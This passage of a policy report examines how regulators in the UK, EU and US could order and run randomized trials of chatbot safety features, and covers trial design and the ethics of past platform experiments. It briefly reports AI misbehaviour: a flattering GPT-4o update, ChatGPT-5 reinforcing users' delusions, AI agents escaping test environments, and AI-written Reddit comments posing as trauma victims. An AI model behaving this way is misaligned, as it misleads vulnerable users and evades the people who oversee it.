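Schedule 9 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* creates a separate power to try out a remedy before making it final. Freshfields' *UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2025) includes these trials among the powers that began on 1 January 2025, and Better Regulation's *Power to conduct implementation trials* gives the same date for the main provision. The printed version of the Act from August 2024 predates this change and marks most of the schedule as not yet in force.

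The process has several steps:

1. The CMA investigates a market and finds that something in it harms competition.
2. It decides that it is minded to impose a remedy concerning the information that consumers receive.
3. It publishes a provisional notice describing the measure, how it will assess the effect, and the last day of the trial. Affected companies get at least 15 days to respond.
4. If the trial still seems appropriate, the CMA publishes a final notice.
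5. It then accepts a company's formal promise to take part, or orders it to.

A government minister can run a trial in a similar way in certain public-interest cases. Ministers can also make regulations that extend the power beyond consumer information. The CMA can control the market's other problems while the trial runs, and it gets extra time to choose its final remedy. A company that breaks the promise or the order can face a penalty.

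This power suits a formal trial better than section 69 does, because it exists to assess remedies and the CMA must say in advance how it will do so. Before 2025 the CMA could recommend that Ofgem test letters to energy customers. It can now test such a remedy itself. However, the schedule doesn't require a control arm, so the quality of a trial would depend on the CMA's own standards. For example, the CMA could apply a measure to everyone for six months, compare the results with the previous six, and call that an implementation trial.

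For chatbots, the CMA would first have to complete a market investigation and find a competition problem. There might be one if parents could not tell which companion apps handled crises well, because companies would then gain little by improving. A safety rating at sign-up might be a suitable remedy, and the CMA could show it to a randomly chosen group of new customers. But this would test whether the rating changes which chatbot people choose, not whether a crisis prompt works on someone already using one.

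### Ofcom and the Online Safety Act

Ofcom is a more natural candidate, since its job includes protecting people from harm online and it has run more relevant trials than any other regulator. Its trials on mock video apps required no special powers, but ordering a live trial would.

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can require a company to supply information for its online-safety work, including information the company must first generate. It can also require remote access so its staff can watch a live test or demonstration of how a service works. Ofcom could use these powers to check whether a crisis prompt appears when a test account types a suicidal message. The act does not mention changing the service for some ordinary users.

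Ofcom could argue that "generating" information includes running an experiment. Section 69 lets the CMA require a firm to obtain or generate information, and explains that this can include varying the firm's conduct for some users. Ofcom could say that this explanation merely spells out what "generate" already means. A company could reply that section 69 shows Parliament knew how to authorize experiments and did not do so for Ofcom. The company's argument is probably better, because an order that changes what thousands of users see needs a clearer basis than an inference from another act.

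The act as passed in 2023 also covers only some chatbots. Ofcom says it covers a chatbot if the service lets users share content with one another, including AI-made characters or text, or if it searches multiple websites or databases. Rules on pornographic content can apply too. A companion app where each user talks privately to one character, with no search and nothing shared, can fall outside the act, which is a serious gap for a trial of companion chatbots. The government said in February 2026 that it would bring all chatbots under the act's duties on illegal content, but this would not by itself give Ofcom a power to experiment.

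Other British law does not fill the gap. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes a legal analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, and the law firm AWO. The analysis found significant gaps in protection in all four scenarios it examined, including one in which a wellbeing chatbot fails to detect a user's worsening mental health. For example, a chatbot counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a company that sells "emotional support" can usually avoid medical device regulation, where regulators are most used to asking for clinical evidence.

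### The EU's rules on real-world testing

The EU AI Act's rules on "testing in real-world conditions" authorize tests that companies want to run. Under Article 60, a company can test certain high-risk AI systems on people before putting them on the market. It must send a plan to the national authority and, in most cases, register the test. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The company must protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

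Article 61 requires participants to give informed consent before they take part. The company must tell them the purpose of the test, how long it will last and that they can leave at any time without giving a reason. The main exception is for law enforcement, so a chatbot company could not rely on it.

These rules would rarely apply to the trials this report covers. The high-risk list includes uses such as hiring, education and access to public services, but not ordinary companion chatbots. Article 60 also concerns systems that are not yet on the market, whereas a live trial studies a product people already use. The amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would allow real-world testing of more high-risk products, but would not give regulators the power to order a trial.

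The AI Act requires a company to get consent when it tests an unreleased high-risk system, but usually not when it runs an A/B test on a companion chatbot's break reminder. Data-protection and consumer law still apply to the A/B test, and they may require consent for some uses of sensitive data.

The European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check compliance or investigate serious risks, and can require the company to provide access for that purpose. It could use this access to test how the model responds to a simulated teenager in crisis, but not to learn what real teenagers do after receiving such a response.

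The AI Act creates the same problem for a control arm as New York's law does. Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. A trial could compare two compliant notices, or add a disclosure of the chatbot's instructions to one arm. To include an arm with no notice, the company would have to show that everyone in it would find it obvious that they were interacting with an AI, which would exclude the people for whom the notice matters most.

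### Information orders from the Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US federal consumer-protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how the companies made money from engagement, how they designed characters, and how they measured and monitored harm before and after releasing a product.

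The orders rest on section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency require companies to file reports and answer specific questions in writing, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. The section is therefore well suited to studying a whole industry, and it covers both companion apps and general-purpose chatbots.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to file reports, but it doesn't mention changing a product, so it is a weak basis for demanding an experiment. But the FTC may not always need a new experiment. Chatbot companies run A/B tests constantly, and some may already have tested a break reminder or a differently worded crisis banner. The agency could ask for the results of every such test, including those that found no effect, which would avoid much of the selective publication that distorts academic research.

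The FTC would then have to rely on outcomes the companies chose to measure. A company that tested whether a reminder annoyed users probably didn't measure whether it improved their sleep. Information orders can also be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social-media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. A chatbot company could replace its model several times in that period.

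### *NYSE v. SEC* and the limits on experimenting by rule

An American agency might instead try to order a trial under its general power to make rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, ordered a trial this way and lost in court.

Stock exchanges charge fees for some trades and pay rebates for others to attract orders. The SEC was concerned that rebates might tempt brokers to send customers' orders to the exchange that paid the broker the most. In December 2018 it adopted a pilot of up to two years to test this. One group of 730 stocks would have a lower cap on fees, a second group of 730 would have no rebates, and the remaining stocks would be a control group.

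The New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq and Cboe challenged the SEC's transaction fee pilot in court, and the SEC suspended the fee changes while the case was pending. In June 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the pilot in *New York Stock Exchange v. SEC*, so no stock was traded under the experimental fees.

The court reasoned that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it. Congress had allowed the SEC to make rules to carry out the purposes of securities law. But the SEC had not concluded that the new fee limits would serve those purposes. It said it did not know what effects the limits would have and wanted data to help it decide whether to regulate. The court called this an "aimless" regulation because it imposed real and unequal costs on companies merely to find out whether there was a problem worth regulating.

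The court treated the SEC's uncertainty as evidence that it had no authority to act. Researchers normally regard uncertainty as the reason for a trial, and equipoise, or uncertainty about which option is better, is part of what makes random assignment acceptable. An agency that admits it doesn't know whether a feature works may therefore be in a weaker legal position than one that confidently requires an untested feature for everyone.

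In 2024 the SEC adopted a lower fee cap for stocks generally, setting it at the level it had wanted to test on 730 of them. The experiment never took place, but the SEC had other evidence by then.

The ruling interprets the federal securities laws and doesn't bind state agencies acting under state law. It also doesn't prevent a company from volunteering for an experiment or Congress from authorizing one. An experiment that relaxes a rule for some firms may also be easier to defend than one that adds a burden. In 2005 the SEC suspended restrictions on short selling for about 1,000 stocks and compared them with others, and it completed that pilot.

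A regulator could also reduce the risk by first deciding that existing evidence justifies a feature, then requiring it in stages with randomly chosen start dates. The rule would then have a purpose beyond collecting data. This is plausible for a crisis prompt, which many experts already support. It would be harder for a break reminder, because there is little evidence to justify requiring one.

The safest solution is for a legislature to explicitly authorize the regulator to order randomized trials, and to specify which features they may cover and what exemptions from other rules would apply. Without such a clause, the FTC or a state attorney general would have to rely on general language, and federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024.

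### The British committee's call for access to models

*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten weaknesses in the country's framework for AI safety. The second was a lack of statutory powers to access models. The AI Security Institute, which ran the trial of personal advice from GPT-4o, depends on voluntary cooperation. The committee warns that this doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

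The committee is mainly concerned about the most capable models, after incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and accessed government systems. Access to a model lets experts question it and examine its answers. But whoever runs a trial of a break reminder needs to control what a company's users see and have a record of what they do afterwards. Even if Parliament gave the institute access to every model it requested, that access alone would not let any public body order such a trial.

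If Parliament legislates, it could deal with both problems in one bill. Section 69 already contains the wording about varying conduct for "some or all users", and Parliament would need to give a similar power to a body responsible for chatbot safety. Enforcing that power may be harder because, as the committee notes, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A company with British staff and paying customers has good reason to obey an order about its British users, but the operator of a small companion app abroad may ignore it.

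## Running a trial inside a company's system

A regulator with the power to order a trial would still have to run it on software the company wrote and operates. The company's engineers would assign the users, run the detector that triggers the feature, record what people do and maintain the chatbot. A mistake in any of these tasks can ruin a trial, even if nobody acts in bad faith. In the best-documented example, Meta let outside academics experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, and it changed Facebook's feed while they were studying it.

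### What the company still controls

Assignment is the easiest part to check, because a regulator can compare the number of users in each arm with the number expected by chance. Random assignment would produce a gap as large as the one in the FCA's credit-card trial only about once in a hundred trials. Equal numbers are less informative, because a company could put its calmest users in one arm and still have the same number in both.

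The regulator can instead prevent the company from choosing which accounts go in each arm. The company first gives an auditor a list of account numbers, and the regulator then issues a random string of characters. A standard formula called a hash function combines each account number with the string to produce a number that looks random but never changes for that account. Accounts with even results go to one arm and those with odd results go to the other. The auditor can repeat the calculation and compare the results with the company's records.

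In a trial of a crisis prompt, the detector determines who enters. If the company raises the detector's threshold halfway through to cut false alarms, later participants will be in more obvious distress than earlier ones. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a critique of research partnerships with social media companies, argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings harder to replicate. The company should therefore save the detector's score for every message as well as the yes-or-no result, so that an analyst can apply one threshold to the whole trial.

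How a company defines an active user can reverse a trial's result. Suppose users in both arms chat for an average of 30 minutes a day. In one arm, a notice telling users that the chatbot is an AI causes 1,000 of the 10,000 users to leave, all of them light users who averaged 3 minutes. Total chatting in that arm falls by 1%. But if the company counts only people who still use the service, the average rises to 33 minutes, and the notice appears to have increased use by 10%. To prevent this, the regulator should fix the list of users on the day of assignment and count everyone on it, including those who leave.

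The regulator can test the logs using its own accounts. Its staff could chat for 61 minutes, dismiss the reminder, open a helpline link and then check that each action appears in the logs. A similar test might have caught the error on Ofcom's mock video app, which recorded some skipped clips as watched.

### How Meta and the academics divided the work

Facebook (2020), now Meta, said when it announced the election project that the researchers would register their plans in advance, ask participants for explicit consent and publish in open-access journals. It also invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the work and comment on it publicly. Wagner attended more than 500 hours of meetings and did 41 interviews. The first four papers came out in July 2023. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) asked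 him who had controlled which parts of the project.

| Part of the project | Outside academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Took none from Meta | Paid for the study |
| Changes to test | Chose among changes that Meta would accept | Refused to build new kinds of intervention |
| Data | Checked code and watched analyses on a shared screen | Held the raw data on individual users |
| Papers | Had the final say on methods and interpretation | Could object on privacy or legal grounds |
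| Order of the papers | Agreed to it | Guided it |

In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta says the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". According to University College Dublin, Meta supplied 12 co-authors for one of the papers but says it had no right to approve the text before publication. Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and thought future projects shouldn't copy it. These descriptions are compatible because the academics were free to reach any conclusion about the questions Meta let them ask.

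A regulator with legal powers would not need permission, but it would face another problem Wagner described. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team of academics wanted data on who follows whom, and understood Meta to have said no. After a journal accepted their paper, a Meta researcher said they could have used network data, since another team on the project had a different kind of it. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

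In either case, a regulator can't demand records it doesn't know exist, so it should first order the company to list everything it records about a conversation and how long it keeps each item.

The order of publication raised similar doubts. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experimental papers first, which they also expected to show the smallest effects. Many of the resulting headlines suggested that Facebook was not the problem. But experiments are also the quickest studies to analyse, and Wagner found no definite evidence that the order was strategic. A regulator can avoid such doubts by setting a publication date for every result before the trial begins.

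### The control arm that changed

One of the four papers, by Guess and colleagues, compared two versions of the Facebook feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. A randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept Facebook's usual algorithm. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the usual algorithm, so a reader could easily conclude that the algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

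However, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible, and the paper did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of these changes using a separate Meta dataset. The share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the trial.

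Suppose the emergency changes cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the trial and did not affect the chronological feed. Under the ordinary algorithm, the gap between the feeds would then have been about 22% instead of 41%. But the shift that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on election day, nearly six weeks into the trial, so the true gap probably lies between those two figures. They also defined untrustworthy content differently from Guess and colleagues, so any correction is approximate.

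The public still doesn't know when most of the changes took effect. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Meta dropped one, aimed at claims of voter fraud, on 30 November. Another reduced a post's reach in proportion to the software's estimate of the probability that it was hate speech or incitement. Meta switched that measure off in early December and on again after the attack on the Capitol in January. The control arm therefore changed more than once during the trial.

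Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and pointed out that they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This is a fair defence of the experiment itself. Random assignment was intact, so the trial correctly compared the two feeds as they ran that autumn. But readers could not have learned from a general warning that the control feed had been unusual for much of the period.

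Munger is more pessimistic in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, arguing that platforms change too quickly for anyone to replicate such studies and that regulators should instead compel companies to disclose the effects of their own products. A regulator could both run trials and require disclosure. The Meta2020 academics waited almost three years for their first papers, but a trial of a break reminder that relies on usage records could run every year.

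### Updates to a chatbot during a trial

Chatbots can change even faster than a social media feed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year. The last update, released over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, made the chatbot much more flattering. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A trial running that week would have included three versions of the chatbot: the previous model, the updated model, and the updated model with the changed prompt.

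Companies don't always announce changes to their chatbots. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT-5 responded to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar margin, although the model name was the same.

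Updating the model during a trial can change a safety feature's effect, because the chatbot's replies are part of what each arm receives. Suppose a crisis prompt raises help-seeking from 10% to 12%. Halfway through the trial, the company releases a model that handles distress better, and now 12% of the control arm seek help, compared with 12.5% of those who see the prompt. The effect has fallen from 2 percentage points to 0.5. Averaging over the whole trial would give an effect of about 1.25 points, which is too low for the old model and too high for the new one.

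The error can be worse if the update reaches one arm first. If only the users who see the prompt have the new model, the trial compares 12.5% with 10%, and the prompt appears to have an effect of 2.5 points, even though most of that would come from the new model.

Freezing the model for the length of the trial would prevent both errors, but it can also keep a harmful version in use. A freeze on ChatGPT starting on 25 April 2025 would have kept users on the flattering model that OpenAI was trying to withdraw. A freeze therefore needs an exception for urgent safety fixes, which the company should apply to all arms at the same time.

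Where a freeze is impractical, the company should attach a record to every reply showing:

- the version of the model and of the system prompt
- the version of the crisis detector and its threshold
- whether the software sent the message to a different model
- any other A/B test that included the user at the time

An analyst can then estimate the effect separately for each version. The company's other A/B tests will cause little bias if it assigns users to them independently of the regulator's trial, since each arm will contain about the same mix of users from those tests. But if, for example, a test of more affectionate replies includes only people who never see a break reminder, it will badly bias the estimate of the reminder's effect.

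If the company wants to release a major update anyway, the regulator could randomize that too. For a few weeks, half of each arm would get the new model and half would keep the old one. Only this remedy allows a fair comparison of how well the feature works with each model, although measuring that difference precisely takes many more users.

An auditor should also check for unreported changes by sending the same test messages to accounts in every arm each day. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, have released a free tool that sends messages through chatbots' ordinary web pages. They capped it at 150 messages every three hours to stay within the companies' limits, but an auditor with the company's cooperation could send more.

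Researchers who run their own chatbot don't depend on a company, but their system can still change during the trial. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week randomized trial of a nutrition chatbot in which the researchers had to retrain one of their models and temporarily lost access to the food diaries that the chatbot relied on.

### Testing through a programming interface

Experiments on a platform's features usually need the platform's collaboration, which platforms rarely give, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a New York University research centre. A public body can avoid this dependence by paying to use a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send messages directly to the model. The UK AI Security Institute did this for its trial of personal advice. But the model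 may behave differently through the API than in the company's own app.

Wang and colleagues sent the same questions to seven chatbot systems through both the API and the ordinary web page. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap between the two routes was about as large as the gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts did not reliably close the gap between routes.

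The gap can be far larger for safety behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o referred simulated users to help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API, but they ran only 14 conversations on each route, so the exact ratio is unreliable. In *Not the Same Protector* (2026), none of four models confirmed the user's safety in any of 30 replies through the API.

A regulator can't use a standard adjustment to correct for the difference between API and chat interface results, because its direction varies between models. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o behaved better in the chat interface than through the API, while ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse.

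Random assignment still works in a trial that uses an API, since both arms have the same model. But the control arm may be a chatbot that hardly anyone uses. If the real app already refers people to help far more often, a crisis prompt would add less there, and the trial will probably overstate its effect. OpenAI also sends some sensitive conversations to a different model, and Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody can test this routing at scale through the API.

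### Browser extensions, settings and phone controls

A browser extension works on the real product because it changes the page after the company sends it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used one to reorder, add or remove posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned participants to one of five new ranking methods or to the usual feeds. The new methods slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.03 standard deviations, and had no detectable effect on wellbeing.

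The extension also recorded time on all three services. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. People may have moved from one service to another, so a trial of break reminders should cover several chatbots at once.

Keeping people in such a trial is difficult. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and answered at least one survey, and only 3,739 answered the last survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between arms. The extension did not change phone apps, so participants could still see the ordinary feed on their phones.

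Chatbot extensions have the same limitation. *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of an extension that shows ChatGPT's environmental impact, therefore asked participants to use ChatGPT only in Chrome for a week. In a trial of a companion app, that request could change the habit under study, since a person who talks to a companion in bed at night is probably using a phone.

Recruitment is slow and expensive too. Of the 419 people who began the eligibility survey for the extension that marks risky replies, only 45 finished the study, and Elangovan and colleagues paid them up to $100 each for two weeks. At $100 each, paying the roughly 12,000 users needed to detect a fall in very long sessions from 20% to 18% would cost about $1.2 million. A national regulator could afford that, but most state attorneys general could not.

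Researchers have nevertheless begun to use extensions to measure outcomes that matter for chatbots, such as mental health. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users and followed the mental health of 664 people over six weeks. But to add a crisis prompt to a chatbot safely, an extension would need a good detector of its own, and it would have to send people's most private messages to that detector.

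Sometimes the company already offers a setting that a trial can use. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment without X's cooperation by having users change its setting for a chronological or algorithmic feed. If a chatbot has an optional break reminder, a regulator could recruit users and ask a randomly chosen half to turn it on. This would also work in phone apps. Some people would ignore the request or turn the reminder off again, so the analysis should compare everyone asked to turn it on with everyone not asked, whether or not they used it.

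Parental controls on a phone offer a similar way to test time limits. A regulator could recruit families and randomly assign half of them to set a one-hour daily limit on a companion app. The phone would enforce the limit and record the time, including time in other apps. But it doesn't have access to the conversation, so it can't trigger a crisis prompt or wait for a suitable moment to interrupt. It also can't easily separate a chatbot from the social media app that contains it, and a teenager can avoid the limit by switching to a school laptop.

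Companies can obstruct all these routes. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising (Belli, 2026, *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*). A company could also unintentionally break an extension overnight by redesigning its chatbot's web page. Legislators could at least forbid companies from suspending users for taking part in a public body's trial.

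### Tests that companies have already run

Before building a trial, a regulator should find out what the company already knows. OpenAI ran an A/B test of the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small number of users, measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The results were good, though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

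The test correctly showed that people liked the new version. It did not measure whether the chatbot was endorsing their doubts or encouraging impulsive decisions, and people often like being agreed with. A regulator that had received only the summary would have seen no reason for concern.

The underlying records would be more useful than a summary of the results. Once a company has randomly assigned users to two versions, anyone with the assignments and the conversations can compare the two groups on a new outcome. A regulator could use software to grade the conversations for flattery, or count how often users in each group mentioned self-harm. It could do this months later if the company had kept the records, so requiring companies to keep them may be more useful than requiring companies to publish results.

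The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires platforms to post a description of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including the conditions tested and certain results. The threshold is sensibly low. A company could avoid this requirement by testing on 999 people, but with about 500 in each arm it could reliably detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more from a starting rate of 20%.

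Platforms must publish a narrower set of results, which cover how much users view or engage with content that those users consider good or bad, that does or doesn't match their stated preferences, or that breaks the platform's rules. A platform that tested a break reminder would apparently have to describe the experiment but not report whether people slept better or spent less time online.

Most companion chatbots probably fall outside the law. The Minnesota Legislature's *Definitions* limits the law to services where account holders create, share and view one another's content for a substantial social purpose. An app where users publish characters for others to talk to might qualify, but one for private conversations with a single companion would not.

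The attorney general can enforce the duty, but the Minnesota Legislature's *Enforcement Authority* (2024) gives individuals no right to sue. The duty looks fairly secure for now. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, is challenging the state's warning-label requirement for social media in court, but not this section. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111*, which amends the section from July 2027, keeps the duty. A chatbot version of the duty would need a list of outcomes that includes total time, responses to crisis prompts, complaints, and any measure of wellbeing the company had collected.

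### Data access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has gone further in opening companies' records. Its Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to public and private data for studying systemic risks, according to Belli, who worked on the access process. The Act's data access right applies to the largest online platforms and search engines, so small companion apps are not covered. Where it applies, the right is especially valuable for studying chatbots, because only the user and the company can see a private conversation.

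This right lets researchers observe what happened but not decide who sees which version. Without that control, even complete records can be misleading. For example, a crisis prompt could appear to harm people only because the detector shows it to those already in distress.

Researchers can partly solve this problem by using the detector's threshold. Suppose the prompt appears whenever a message scores 0.80 or more. Users whose messages scored 0.79 and 0.81 are probably very similar, but only the second group saw the prompt, so a difference in what they did next is good evidence of the prompt's effect. However, this comparison covers only borderline cases. People in the most obvious danger score far above the threshold, and the data include no similar group who didn't see the prompt.

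## The ethics of experimenting on chatbot users

To find out whether a plain helpline message leads anyone to seek help, a regulator would have to withhold it from some people who have just told a chatbot that they want to die. A regulator should not withhold the message from users who clearly say they are suicidal, even though no trial has shown that it helps them. The regulator can answer most of the practical questions in other ways. Withholding break reminders or disclosures from a control group is much easier to defend.

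### Equipoise and the empty control arm

Researchers normally need equipoise before they assign people at random, which means that experts must be genuinely uncertain which arm is better for participants. The usual version of this idea comes from the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman, who argued in 1987 that the uncertainty only has to exist in the expert community as a whole. Doctors nearly always have a hunch about which treatment is better, so requiring each of them to have no opinion would stop almost every trial. Under Freedman's version, a doctor who prefers one treatment can enrol patients in good conscience as long as equally well-informed colleagues prefer the other.

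Crisis prompts arguably meet this standard, since their benefit is unproven and some users have found referrals distressing. Experts can also agree and be wrong. In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. In a trial of two of these drugs, 63 patients taking them died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size.

Few experts in suicide prevention think that a person planning suicide is better off without a helpline number, though they disagree about how much good it does and how best to offer it. Suppose a helpline message raises help-seeking by 1.4 percentage points, the average effect in the American government trials. In a trial with 7,640 people per arm, about 107 people in the control arm would miss out on help they would otherwise have sought. If the message lowered help-seeking by the same amount, about 107 people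 in the other arm would miss out instead. Experts don't think benefit and harm are about equally likely, so a regulator can't treat these risks as equal.

Never testing the message can also harm users. If the message lowers help-seeking by 1.4 percentage points and 1,000 distressed users see it each week, about 730 people a year will fail to seek help because of it, and nobody will know. This is a good reason to look for trial designs that can detect harm without a control arm that receives nothing.

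Equipoise is much easier to establish for break reminders, which remain untested in chatbots, and for "not human" notices, which researchers disagree about. Users assigned to an arm without these messages lose nothing known to benefit them. In a trial of the notices, users who see them may need closer monitoring than those who don't.

### Designs that keep the helpline in every arm

The simplest alternative is to compare two prompts, such as a phone number and a button that connects the user to a counsellor. Both groups get help that experts consider reasonable, and the regulator learns which version more people use. But if both prompts do nothing, or both drive away the same number of people, the trial will show no difference between the groups.

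A regulator can also give everyone the legal minimum and add something for one arm, much as the first Koko trial did. This design suits places where the law already requires a referral, and it is the easiest to explain to the public because nobody gets less than before.

A third possibility is to test users who score just below the detector's threshold. Suppose a company shows its crisis prompt when a message scores 0.80 or more. Users who score between 0.60 and 0.80 currently see nothing, so the regulator could show the prompt to a randomly chosen half of them. This would compare the prompt with no prompt, and nobody would lose a prompt they would otherwise have seen. The result would apply only to people whose distress is ambiguous, but they matter because a forceful prompt is most likely to annoy or alarm someone who is not in crisis. The regulator would have to make sure that the company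 had not set its threshold high to enlarge the control group.

If a company has no crisis prompt yet, the regulator can stagger the rollout using random start dates. This is fairest when the delay has a reason other than the trial. For example, if a helpline can handle only a limited number of extra callers each month, some users have to wait, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who. If the company could turn the prompt on for everyone at once, a staggered rollout is equivalent to a temporary control group with no prompt, because users are made to wait only for the sake of the trial.

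### Facebook, Koko and Zurich

Three earlier experiments caused an outcry even though none of them took a helpline away from anyone. In January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people for a week to test whether emotions spread through social networks. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another, and it hid similar numbers of posts at random from control groups. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative words.

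Facebook's emotional contagion experiment drew two main complaints when its results appeared in a scientific journal in June 2014, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. Critics objected that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. The paper's only entry condition was viewing Facebook in English, so the design did not exclude teenagers or people with depression.

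The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. They added that Facebook's software always chose which posts to show, that the hidden posts remained visible on friends' own pages, and that software had counted the words without any researcher reading them. These points make serious harm to the average user unlikely. But an average change of one word in a thousand doesn't rule out a larger effect on a few people who were already depressed.

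The review failed because each institution had a reason to think the rules did not apply to it. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its ethics programme did not cover an experiment that Facebook had run for its own purposes. Facebook, as a private company, was not bound by the federal research rules. The journal's editor defended the decision to publish in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of consent and opting out. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, published a commentary arguing that, under federal guidance, at least one institution should take responsibility for ensuring that some review takes place. A trial involving a regulator, a company and a university could easily go unreviewed for the same reason unless the three name one reviewer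 at the start.

Koko's experiment involved people who had come for emotional support. In January 2023 its co-founder Robert Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to help write about 30,000 messages to some 4,000 people. Volunteers could send the model's draft, edit it or ignore it. Morris said people rated these messages more highly than ones written by humans alone, but that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them. Koko withdrew the feature.

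Critics objected that people in distress had not agreed to take part in an experiment and that no ethics committee had approved it. Morris replied that nobody had unknowingly chatted with GPT-3, that volunteers chose whether to use the feature, that a label told recipients the bot had helped, and that Koko collected no identifying data. Morris also admitted that the announcement could have been clearer. If every message had a label, it isn't clear when people "learned" that a machine was involved, and outsiders couldn't check without a published plan for the experiment. A chatbot regulator could avoid this problem by publishing the exact wording shown to each arm no later than the end of the trial.

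The most deceptive of the three took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members who invite others to argue against their views. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* describes how University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments there from November 2024 to March 2025. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments. The accounts claimed to belong to a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. According to the forum's moderators, another model guessed some users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts so the comments could be tailored to them.

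The forum's rules banned AI-written comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes information scientist Casey Fiesler calling the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I’ve ever seen". The moderators were angry that the researchers had manipulated members without asking first. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Ho (2025) reported that Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical".

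The researchers argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible, that a person had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish. Unlike Facebook's experiment, this one had gone to an ethics committee, which had given the team non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules.

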